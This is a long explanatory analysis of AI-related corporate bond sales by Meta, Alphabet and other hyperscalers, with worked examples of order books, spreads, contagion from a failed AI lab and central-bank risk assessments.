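If everyone does the same, expecting a certain cover is enough to produce it. Investors who together want $15 billion will order about $58 billion, which is what Meta's banks received at the peak in November. The same total could also have come from investors who wanted the full $58 billion. Real demand was probably somewhere in between, but nobody can tell where from the cover alone.

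Habit may be one reason the cover was so stable. Meta's November figure was about the same as the average peak for other large US technology companies' sales in 2026, according to 观点网. Investors who expect orders for every such sale to reach about four times the amount on offer have a reason to keep asking for four times what they want, even as they demand wider spreads.

An investor who asks for too much may receive more bonds than it wants. If half of the other orders are withdrawn, the investor who asked for $195 million might receive about $100 million, twice what it wanted. It will probably sell the extra bonds as soon as it can, and if others do the same, the price will fall.

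### Orders lost as the spread tightens

Banks learn more from what happens to the orders when they cut the spread. The table shows an invented example for a $10 billion sale:

| Spread in basis points | Orders, $ billions | Cover |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 40 | 4.0 |
| 110 | 30 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 18 | 1.8 |
| 95 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 6 | 0.6 |

If the banks stop at 100, they lose 55% of the peak orders but still have more than enough to sell the bonds. Going to 95 would save the company another $5 million a year, but it would leave no margin for inflated orders and few investors who still want to buy more bonds once trading starts.

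A small drop in orders is therefore good for the investors who stayed, but it may also mean the company could have borrowed for less. When Amazon's banks cut the spreads on its sterling bonds by 15 to 17 basis points in September, orders fell by only about 11%. That suggests either that most of the demand was real or that the banks could have cut the spreads further.

The size of the cut is also a poor measure of success, because it depends on the spread the banks first suggest. MT Newswires' *Meta Commences Six-Part High-Grade US Debt Sale, Seeks Up to $25 Billion* (2026) reported that the banks first suggested a spread of up to 180 basis points on Meta's 40-year bond in April. If that bond paid 12 basis points more than the 30-year one, as in October 2025, its final spread was a little below 145, a cut of at least 35. The cut on the longest bond in November was almost as large, at 30 basis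 points, though the final spread was much wider.

### Concessions and trading after the sale

The concession is a better measure of what a sale cost, but only if the estimate of fair value is sound. In Meta's October 2025 sale, the new 30-year bond paid 98 basis points over Treasuries. A very similar Meta bond due in 2054 had recently traded at a spread of 94, up 10 that day, according to PitchBook. The concession was therefore 4 basis points if fair value is taken from the older bond's latest spread, or 14 if it is taken from the spread before that day's move.

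The larger figure is closer to the sale's true cost if investors sold the older bond to make room for the new one. The widening also caused a loss for investors who already owned the 2054 bond. That bond has a duration of about 14, so a 10-basis-point rise in its yield reduced the value of the $3.25 billion issue by roughly $45 million. Meta did not have to pay for this, but its banks will approach some of those investors about the next sale.

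Banks usually hope that a new bond's spread will narrow slightly once trading begins. If it narrows a lot, the borrower probably paid too much. If it widens, the buyers have done worse than those who waited.

Strong demand did not protect buyers of Oracle's 30-year bond from a quick loss in 2025. Investors ordered more than four times the $18 billion of debt Oracle sold, and the 30-year part paid 125 basis points over Treasuries. By October 30, that spread had widened to 158 basis points. The change in spread alone would have cost investors about 4.5% of the price, or $160 million on the $3.5 billion issue.

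A bond can lose value because government yields rise, all corporate spreads widen, or another hyperscaler announces a sale the following week. So it makes sense to compare the new bond's spread with those of similar companies over the same days, and to treat a move of one or two basis points as noise.

### Meta and Alphabet in euros

Meta sold its first euro bonds on November 4, the day after the dollar sale. Business Standard's *Meta kicks off first euro bond sale in latest test for tech sector* (2026) reported that the banks offered maturities from four to 38 years. Rijo took the terms from Meta's filings:

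| Due | Amount | Coupon | Banks' fee, % of amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | €1.75 billion | 4.300% | 0.10 |
| 2033 | €1.25 billion | 4.650% | 0.12 |
| 2035 | €1 billion | 4.900% | 0.15 |
| 2038 | €1.75 billion | 5.400% | 0.20 |
| 2044 | €1.75 billion | 6.050% | 0.30 |
| 2065 | €1.5 billion | 6.400% | 0.40 |

Orders reached €53 billion, a record for a company borrowing in euros. By the usual measure this was a triumph, and the banks cut the spread by about 37 basis points on both the shortest and longest bonds. But Alphabet had sold €6 billion of bonds two days earlier with far fewer orders, and it paid less. The comparison below draws on Ehsan (2026), in *Meta Paid 1.4 Times What Alphabet Did to Borrow in Euros*:

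| | Meta | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | €9 billion | €6 billion |
| Orders | €53 billion | just over €17 billion |
| Cover | 5.9 | 2.8 |
| Ratings | Aa3 and AA- | Aa2 and AA+ |
| Yield on the 2038 bond (Alphabet: 2039) | 5.426% | 4.894% |
| Spread over mid-swaps on the 2044 bond (Alphabet: 2045) | 263 basis points | 185 basis points |

Meta's cover was twice Alphabet's, but its spreads were 1.39 to 1.50 times as wide on the bonds with the closest maturities. On the €1.75 billion due in 2044, the difference of 78 basis points costs Meta about €13.7 million a year. Meta's yields were only 7% to 14% higher than Alphabet's, because both companies pay the same benchmark rate in addition to their spreads.

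The generous opening spread probably attracted many of Meta's orders. European investors were also buying their first Meta euro bonds, while many of them already held Alphabet's. A fund that liked both companies equally could still order more from Meta, because it had more room for Meta's debt and earned more on it.

### How AI spreads changed after June

In the June Reuters report, Victoria Fernandez of Crossmark still saw strong demand for hyperscalers' bonds. Their spreads widened over the summer, and Alphabet had to offer a large concession on its August sale, according to a BNY research note cited in *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt*, a September 22 Reuters article published by KSL. By then, AI-related borrowers were paying about 115 basis points over Treasuries, compared with 78 for the whole investment-grade market.

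The gap then grew. MarketWatch's *Data centers run on debt* (2026) reported that AI bonds traded at 148 basis points on November 5, compared with 77 for all other investment-grade bonds. Brill put the whole market in the high 70s on November 30.

| Date in 2026 | AI-related bonds, basis points | Comparison, basis points |
|---|---|---|
| September 22 | about 115 (Goldman Sachs) | 78 for the whole market (ICE BofA) |
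| November 5 | 148 (BofA) | 77 for the market without AI bonds (BofA) |
| November 30 | – | High 70s for the whole market (Brill) |

Unlike the November comparison, the September one includes AI bonds, which made up about 5% of the investment-grade index by late October. Removing 5% of the market at a spread of 115 basis points leaves an average of about 76 basis points for other borrowers in September. On these figures, AI spreads rose by 33 basis points in six weeks, while other borrowers' spreads rose by one.

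That calculation is rough because Goldman and BofA may count different companies as AI borrowers. Hyperscalers also sell many long bonds, which usually have wider spreads, so some of the gap with other borrowers is due to maturity. But longer maturities are unlikely to explain why the gap almost doubled between September and November.

Concessions also rose. Goldman found that borrowers paid an average concession of about 18 basis points on AI-related sales in early November, compared with less than 7 for other borrowers, according to 华尔街见闻's *美股科技股重挫后，高盛称AI债务供给压力正在信用市场累积* (2026). The average for AI-related sales since the start of 2025 was about 8, so until recently these sales had cost borrowers little more than others. The November average covers only a few days and a handful of very large sales, so it could easily change.

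On a $15 billion sale, a concession of 18 basis points instead of 8 costs another $15 million a year. Even if Meta paid 18 basis points in November, that would be only a fifth of the roughly 90 added to its overall spread since April. The rest came from the fall in the price of its existing bonds before the sale began. A company that looks only at the concession may think it has borrowed cheaply when the spread on all its bonds has risen.

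Other large borrowers had a much easier time. The insurance broker Aon sold $13.5 billion of bonds in September to pay for an acquisition and drew $65 billion of orders. Its banks cut the spread on the 30-year part by 35 basis points. Loren Moran, a portfolio manager at Wellington Management, told Reuters that bonds recently sold by drug companies and insurers to fund acquisitions had needed little or no concession, because investors wanted to buy bonds from companies other than hyperscalers.

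### Why AI borrowers have to pay more

#### Too many bonds

Most of the investors in the September Reuters article blamed the higher spreads on the volume of borrowing, not the risk of default. Russell Brownback of BlackRock said some AA-rated AI companies were paying spreads closer to those of BBB borrowers. Lon Erickson of Thornburg said Meta's and Alphabet's bonds had consistently paid more than other similarly rated companies' bonds.

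The timing of the November widening fits this explanation. Hyperscalers sold $67 billion of bonds between late October and November 5, and their total for the year passed Goldman's full-year forecast. Microsoft sold more than $25 billion, its first dollar bonds since 2017, less than a day after Goldman had predicted that it would not need to borrow that quarter. (Brill's totals from late November show no debt for Microsoft and only the April sale for Meta, so they must leave out these sales.)

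Meta also gave investors little warning. Speaking to analysts, its finance chief mentioned no particular plan to borrow, yet three weeks later Meta had completed both November sales. Nick Elfner of Breckinridge Capital Advisors had told Reuters in September that surprise sales can make later ones more expensive.

Investors had also earned very little for taking the risk. Goldman calculated that dollar investment-grade bonds had returned only 0.1% more than government bonds so far in 2026. Investors who had bought new AI bonds all year and seen their spreads widen had good reason to ask for a larger concession.

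#### Doubts about the companies

Meta pays wider spreads than Alphabet, and the amount each has borrowed does not explain the difference. By Brill's count, Alphabet had borrowed about $80 billion in 2026 before the November sales, more than three times as much as Meta. If investors cared only about the supply of each company's bonds, Alphabet's spreads should have been wider.

Investors had specific reasons to worry about Meta. On October 30, four days before the dollar sale, S&P lowered its outlook on Meta's rating to negative, citing commitments that do not appear as debt on Meta's balance sheet. Meta's free cash flow had also turned negative, to -$2.12 billion. According to Reuters' *Meta raises $15 billion in five-part US bond sale* (2026), Moody's was less worried and expected Meta to keep more cash than debt.

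Ehsan notes that the gap between Meta's and Alphabet's spreads was larger on long bonds, and suggests that lenders charge most for the years when AI returns are hardest to predict. That may be true, but weaker borrowers usually pay a larger premium on long bonds whatever their business. The gap is therefore better evidence that investors considered Meta the riskier company than of their views on AI in the 2040s.

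Doubts about AI also affect the whole group. Colby Stilson of Brown Advisory told Reuters that his firm was being selective partly because it could not see what return the companies would earn on their investment. Goldman's analysts thought the companies needed to show evidence of AI income before 2028 or risk lower ratings. The analysts did not expect even several downgrades to shut them out of the market, because most start with high ratings.

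#### A bad market for everyone

General market stress is the weakest explanation for the wider AI spreads. The S&P 500 fell 4.4% on November 5, after election victories by Democrats who had promised to restrict data centers. Meta had already priced its dollar bonds on November 3 and its euro bonds on November 4. The fall in share prices therefore could not have affected either sale, though investors may have worried about the election beforehand.

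Goldman's data do show some wider pressure. Its measure of dollar investment-grade spreads was within 4 basis points of the March high of 93 even before shares fell, and its analysts expected spreads to pass that high by early December. Brill's figure from November 30 suggests they did not, though he may have used a different index. Spreads of 80 or 90 basis points are far below crisis levels.

Rising government yields made borrowing more expensive. The coupon on Meta's five-year bonds rose 165 basis points, from 4.20% in October 2025 to 5.85% in November 2026. The spread on its 30-year bonds rose 122 basis points over the same period, and spreads on shorter bonds usually rise by less. At least 43 basis points of the increase in the five-year coupon therefore probably came from government yields, which raise costs for every borrower.

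#### What would separate supply from doubt

The volume of bonds probably explains most of the increase that all the hyperscalers have faced, while doubts about individual companies explain much of the difference between them. The two causes overlap, so they are hard to measure separately.

Limits on data center construction could help show whether the main problem is the supply of AI bonds or investors' doubt that the spending will pay off. Oliver Chambers, a portfolio manager at Clark Capital, told MarketWatch that slower building might reduce borrowing and give the companies' revenue time to catch up. If supply is the main problem, existing AI bonds should then rise in price. If doubt is the main problem, delays could make investors more nervous, because the companies would wait longer for income from projects they had already started.

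December offers a quicker test because companies usually sell few bonds then, which Goldman expected to help spreads narrow. If AI spreads narrow in December and widen again when the hyperscalers return in January, supply is probably the main cause. If they stay wide despite the lull, doubts about the companies probably matter more.

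## Who bears the risk, and what other borrowers pay

Banks have sold AI debt to Canadian index funds, British pension funds, American high-yield funds and insurers in many countries. Spreading the debt this widely keeps each investor's share small. But repayment of most of it depends at least partly on customers paying enough for AI to cover the cost of the data centers. If they do not, many more investors will lose money.

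### More owners of similar risks

Suppose a fund makes ten loans of $10 million each. Every borrower has a 2% chance of failing within a year, and a failure costs the fund half the loan. The expected loss is $1 million, whether or not the failures are related. If the borrowers fail independently, the chance that three or more fail in the same year is less than one in a thousand. If they all succeed or fail together, the fund has a 2% chance of losing $50 million.

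Now suppose ten funds each take a tenth of every loan. None of them can lose more than $5 million, which is much safer than one fund holding the whole $50 million. But if each fund uses the room this creates to buy a tenth of each of nine other sets of AI loans, it again has $50 million at risk from a single cause.

Real AI borrowers fall between these extremes. Amazon also earns money from retail and Alphabet from advertising, so either could probably repay its bonds even if its AI investments did poorly, but a data center owner whose only tenant is an AI company might not be able to.

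Investors can build up exposure to AI without noticing. An insurer might own bonds from Amazon, from Stingray, which rents its data center to Amazon, and from a utility that supplies power to data centers. The Japanese investment company SoftBank recently raised more than $11 billion to invest in OpenAI, in the largest high-yield bond sale on record, according to *تمويل الذكاء الاصطناعي يعيد تشكيل أسواق الدين العالمية* (Healy, Herbert and Chan, 2026), a Financial Times article that Al Bayan carried in Arabic. Buyers of those bonds lent to SoftBank, but their repayment depends partly on OpenAI.

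Chip makers, data center developers and power suppliers also lend to one another, which makes it harder for pension funds and insurers to work out how much they have at risk. Scott Schulte of Barclays, who in June had called AI debt a small part of the market, told Healy and colleagues that a problem anywhere in this closely linked system would affect everyone. Lucas Baynes of Vanguard pointed out that the new bonds depend on the same investment cycle as technology shares. Investors who own bonds to steady their portfolios when shares fall may therefore get less protection from them.

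The riskier debt has ended up mostly outside banks. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) lists high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private-debt funds among the holders. Direct lending funds, which lend to companies without a bank in between, have quadrupled their lending to AI and information technology companies in five years, to about 15% of their portfolios, according to *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Some of these funds have already had to sell assets because individual investors wanted their money back.

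### What happens when an AI company stops paying

This example combines the earlier data center bond and chip loan examples to follow one failure. Suppose an AI laboratory has agreed to pay a cloud company $960 million a year for five years of computing power. The cloud company has borrowed $2.4 billion to buy $3 billion of chips. It also rents the $1 billion data center in the lease example, and a hyperscaler has backstopped the rent. Each year the cloud company pays $600 million on the chip loan, $130 million in rent and $100 million in other costs.

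After two years the laboratory runs out of money. Its shareholders lose their investment first. The take-or-pay contract entitles the cloud company to the remaining $2.88 billion, but the bankrupt laboratory will pay only part of that, perhaps very little.

The cloud company finds new customers who pay $576 million a year, 40% less than it received before. After rent and other costs, it has $346 million left for a $600 million loan payment, so it defaults. The lenders are owed about $1.55 billion, and if the chip loan is non-recourse, they can take only the chips. If the chips have lost 40% of their value each year, they will sell for about $1.08 billion, and the lenders will lose $470 million.

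A chip maker may share this loss. According to EconoTimes, the Federal Reserve found that makers of AI chips sometimes guarantee the chips' future value, which helps customers borrow to buy them. If a chip maker had guaranteed a value of $1.3 billion here, it would pay $220 million, and the lenders' loss would fall to about $250 million.

Once the lenders have taken the chips, the cloud company has no use for the building and stops paying rent. The data center's owner still owes its bondholders $832 million and has about eight months of reserves. The hyperscaler must now pay the lease's termination fee or take over as tenant. If it takes over, the bondholders still receive their rent. The hyperscaler loses $39 million a year, or $312 million over the remaining eight years, if it can re-rent the space only for 30% less rent, but it may lose nothing if it needs the space itself.

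| Who loses, in $ millions | With a backstop | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Chip lenders | 470 | 470 |
| Hyperscaler | 0 to 312, over eight years | 0 |
| Data center bondholders | 0 | 224 |

(The bondholders' loss assumes that the owner finds a new tenant at 30% less rent and refinances on the terms in the earlier example. The chip lenders have no guarantee from the chip maker.)

Without a backstop, the data center's owner would also lose its investment. If a bond fund holds the bonds, its savers bear the loss because their shares in the fund fall in value. If enough of them withdraw their money, the fund has to sell other bonds, which lowers prices for investors who never lent to a data center. If an insurer holds the bonds, the loss reduces its own capital, because it still owes its customers the full amount of their policies.

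Banks are less directly exposed to the laboratory's failure, but they can still lose money through the funds they lend to. If a private credit fund owns $1 billion of chip loans and has borrowed $400 million from a bank, the fund can lose $600 million before the bank loses anything. A bank is in a worse position if the laboratory fails during construction, because the bank may still hold a bridge loan and the hyperscaler's backstop may not have started.

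A hyperscaler could easily absorb one failure of this size. Several at once would be harder, because they would probably come when its own AI business was also earning less than expected. A hyperscaler that has invested in the laboratory could lose its stake, a customer and the money it pays under the backstop. Such overlaps are common. Frost, Kansal and colleagues (2026) found in *Circular relationships among AI firms* that 55.2% of the investment AI firms received between 2021 and 2025 came from other AI firms. Deals between a supplier and its customer made up 16.1% of investments between AI firms by number but 46.4% by value, so they were larger on average than the other deals.

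### What the $4 trillion figures count

Three central banks tried in November to measure how much the largest technology companies have promised to pay.

| Central bank | Companies | Included | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle | Leases not yet begun, guarantees and contract commitments | Over $3 trillion |
| Bank of England | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, SpaceX | Debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities | Just over $4 trillion |
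| European Central Bank (ECB) | Large technology companies | AI commitments off the balance sheet | Over $4 trillion |

EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) describes what the British figure includes, and Faisal's *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (2026) lists the companies. The ECB's figure comes from Lichtenberg's *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (2026).

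The American and British figures are consistent. The Fed's seven companies also had more than $800 billion of ordinary debt, which brings their total to at least $3.8 trillion. The ECB's figure is higher than the Fed's even though both leave out debt, so the ECB probably counted more companies or more kinds of promises.

None of these figures is an estimate of losses. The companies will receive buildings, chips and power for much of the money, and they will pay on a guarantee only if someone else fails to. The Fed's figures are also mostly undiscounted. If a company pays $1 trillion of rent in equal amounts over 15 years, those payments are worth about $690 billion today at a 5% discount rate.

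The totals are more useful for showing how little the companies can cut back, because a hyperscaler can cancel a data center it has only planned but can't easily leave a 15-year lease.

### How worried the central banks are

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, became more worried during 2026. In January, Aldasoro and colleagues wrote that the risks to financial stability "appear moderate". In its Annual Economic Report in June, the BIS compared the AI boom with the canal and railway booms of the 19th century and the dot-com boom, all of which ended with a fall in investment and a recession.

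According to Lichtenberg, BIS economists based part of their case on a model of companies competing for a prize that only a few can win. In the simplest version of such a model, a company's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If five equal companies compete for a market worth $1 trillion, each raises its spending to $160 billion, for a total of $800 billion. If the market turns out to be worth only $600 billion, the group loses $200 billion, even though each company chose sensibly given what its rivals were spending.

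The BIS also worried about how the companies pay for this race, because they disclose little about their private arrangements and a borrower could pledge the same asset to more than one lender. Zhang Tao, the BIS representative for Asia and the Pacific, said that a correction could unfold much faster than past banking crises because hedge funds and private credit funds supply so much of the money. The BIS did not call the boom a bubble. *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026), an October BIS bulletin, found that companies were paying for a rising share of AI investment with long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements.

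The Bank of England has also become more concerned. In its *Financial Stability Report* (2025), the Bank expected AI companies to fund about half of their infrastructure spending with outside money, mostly debt, and warned that losses on those loans could grow if asset prices fell. In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, it described the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and thought stress in one market was now more likely to spread to others. It also found that little stress had spread so far and that the British financial system had coped well.

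The ECB sees the foreign-currency sales as part of the problem. Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026) reported that the ECB traced euro area investors' direct exposure to the bonds that technology companies had sold in euros. Amazon's and Alphabet's new buyers in Europe took on a risk that American investors would otherwise have kept.

Still, the ECB judged banks' exposure to a fall in AI assets to be immaterial in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), though banks could suffer through their links with funds and insurers. The ECB also simulated a severe shock to private credit markets and found "limited" direct losses for euro area financial institutions, according to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*. The ECB warned that these losses could become more serious if lending to AI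 companies kept growing quickly.

American banks have more at stake. The Fed put the exposure of the largest banks at close to $1 trillion, counting the technology companies, data center developers, private credit funds and utilities involved in the financing. Much of this is presumably lending to strong companies, and the Fed considers the banking system sound. Market participants are more worried. In a New York Fed survey in September and October, 87% of 23 contacts named AI among the most likely shocks to the financial system, up from 50% of 20 contacts in the spring.

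The central banks all find that banks could probably survive the measurable direct losses. They are less sure about the links between funds, insurers and technology companies, where disclosure is poor. The Bank of England is testing how private markets would behave under stress and plans to publish the full results in the second quarter of 2027.

### What other companies pay

The AI boom can also hurt companies that have nothing to do with AI, because they borrow from the same investors. Healy and colleagues reported that many of these companies now time their bond sales to avoid the technology companies' largest deals, and that some borrow for shorter periods to avoid competing with them. Even if its spread stays the same, a company that waits may face higher yields, and one that borrows for five years instead of ten has to refinance sooner.

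In September, BNP Paribas predicted that AI borrowing would end the long rally in corporate bonds. Its analysts expected average investment-grade spreads to widen by 6 basis points for euro bonds and 7 for dollar bonds by the end of the year (Stanciuc, 2026, *BNP says AI borrowing will end the credit bull market*). With spreads 6 basis points wider, a European manufacturer selling €500 million of bonds would pay an extra €300,000 a year in interest. BNP Paribas earns fees from selling Amazon's bonds and has lent to the French AI company Mistral, so it had little reason to exaggerate the harm.

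Stanciuc also described an August analysis by the ECB. Technology companies accounted for almost a tenth of new corporate bonds in euros, and Amazon and Alphabet were the largest nonfinancial borrowers in the market in 2026. The ECB worried more about crowding out than about defaults, because index funds that must buy more hyperscaler bonds have less money for other borrowers' bonds.

American spreads show little sign of this so far. By the end of November, only AI borrowers' spreads had widened sharply. The average for the whole dollar investment-grade market had hardly changed since late September, so BNP Paribas's dollar forecast had not come true by then.

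Andy Chorlton of the asset manager M&G told Healy and colleagues that investors were treating AI companies and everyone else as two separate markets, but he expected AI companies' higher borrowing costs to spread to all highly rated companies eventually. If a AA-rated technology company pays as much as a BBB-rated manufacturer, some investors will sell the manufacturer's bonds and buy the technology company's safer ones, until the manufacturer has to pay more too.

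The Fed found that spreads on weaker borrowers' high-yield debt had risen slightly since its previous report, while investment-grade spreads had changed little, according to 第一财经's *美联储重磅报告* (2026). Inflation and slower growth could explain the increase as well as AI borrowing can.

### What governments pay

Governments compete for some of the same money. This year the yield on ten-year US government bonds reached its highest level since 2007, and Fed chair Kevin Warsh and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent think technology companies are competing with the government for capital. Marion Le Morhedec of Fidelity International told Healy and colleagues that technology debt appeals to investors who have become less tolerant of government deficits. Henrietta Pacquement of Allspring said some countries had begun scheduling their bond auctions to avoid periods of heavy AI borrowing.

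Hyperscalers' bond sales are small compared with government debt. The Bank of England expects them to sell more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 amount, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 1% of the $31 trillion Treasury market. For 2027, BNP Paribas forecasts $400 billion of hyperscaler bonds and $3.7 trillion of net new debt from all borrowers, so hyperscalers would account for at most 11% of the increase.

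#### How hedging pushes up Treasury yields

Matthew Hornbach of Morgan Stanley attributed some of the Treasury selling to dealers protecting themselves against losses on technology bonds. Dealers are banks that buy and sell bonds on their own account. Suppose a dealer has not yet found buyers for $1 billion of a new thirty-year corporate bond with a duration of 14. If yields rise by a tenth of a percentage point, the dealer loses about $14 million.

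To protect itself, the dealer borrows Treasuries and sells them. If the Treasuries have a duration of 15, it needs to sell about $933 million of them. When yields rise, the Treasuries fall in price, and the dealer can buy them back for about $14 million less than it sold them for, which cancels its loss on the corporate bond. But selling that many Treasuries also pushes their price down a little and their yield up.

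The hedge covers only changes in government yields. If investors lose confidence in the company and its spread widens, the dealer still takes a loss.

Once the dealer sells the corporate bond, it buys the Treasuries back, so the effect of one deal should disappear within days or weeks. Yields stay higher only if new deals arrive as fast as dealers unwind the old hedges. An investor who permanently replaces Treasuries with technology bonds has a more lasting effect.

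#### Hedging compared with inflation and deficits

When Alphabet announced its large dollar sale in August, Treasury yields rose by 3 to 4 basis points, partly because of news about the Fed. Government yields probably accounted for at least 43 basis points of the rise in Meta's five-year borrowing cost between October 2025 and November 2026. A few basis points of temporary hedging pressure cannot explain a change that large.

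The central banks mostly blame inflation and deficits for the rise in yields. According to the Bank of England, British yields rose mainly because expensive energy and steady growth led to expectations of higher interest rates. In France, political and budget worries played a larger part. The ECB named inflation and concern about public finances as causes of the general rise in long-term yields.

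AI investment itself may have a larger effect on interest rates. When companies want to build much more, they compete for savings, and rates rise even if dealers hedge nothing. The Bank of England thinks this may be pushing up real interest rates (rates after inflation) around the world, but does not say by how much.

If AI borrowing permanently raised Treasury yields by even 5 basis points, the US government would eventually pay an extra $15.5 billion a year in interest on $31 trillion of debt. The hyperscalers would pay about $2.7 billion more a year if spreads were 90 basis points wider on all $305 billion of their 2026 bonds. Taxpayers could therefore pay more for the AI boom than the hyperscalers do through wider spreads, though nobody has shown that the effect on Treasury yields is as large as 5 basis points.

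### Why the damage might stay limited

The hyperscalers have high credit ratings and large earnings, and they can stop building. Analysts expect the five companies to spend $777 billion in 2026, and cutting that by a quarter would free about $194 billion a year. A default on Amazon's or Alphabet's bonds is therefore very unlikely in the next few years.

But those cuts would move the losses to weaker companies. Lichtenberg reported the BIS's warning that chip makers, contractors, AI laboratories and their lenders would all lose revenue at the same time, and that engineering and construction firms had little capacity to absorb losses. Alphabet's ability to cut spending can reassure buyers of its bonds, but it is one of the main dangers for anyone who has lent to a data center developer.

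The ratings also depend on future growth. Torsten Slok of Apollo told Healy and colleagues that the hyperscalers' credit depends on their operating cash flow rising from $600 billion to $2 trillion. If that does not happen, he expects spreads to widen, investment to stop and the American economy to slow.

Wider ownership of the debt provides some protection, but it matters more which investors own the debt than how many there are. Pension funds and life insurers usually borrow little to buy bonds and can often hold them to maturity, so a fall in price does not necessarily force them to sell. Funds that must repay investors on demand, or that have borrowed from banks, are more likely to spread losses to others.

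In August, J.P. Morgan's analysts estimated in *Hyperscalers Have $1.7T Debt Capacity for AI* that hyperscalers could borrow much more. They described that summer's fall in AI bond prices as orderly and saw no deterioration in the underlying businesses. They counted 31 borrowers with more than $576 billion of bonds in total, and noted that securitized data center debt, which pays investors from a pool of rents or loans, had held up better than AI companies' own bonds.

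Events since August mostly support them on the hyperscalers. Meta could still borrow heavily in November, though it paid more to do so. Smaller borrowers had a harder time that month, and some shelved their bond sales. The Bank of England also found that weaker borrowers faced higher refinancing costs, EconoTimes reported. Many data center owners will have to refinance their lease-backed bonds in 2030 or 2031, and they will need lenders to be more willing to lend by then.
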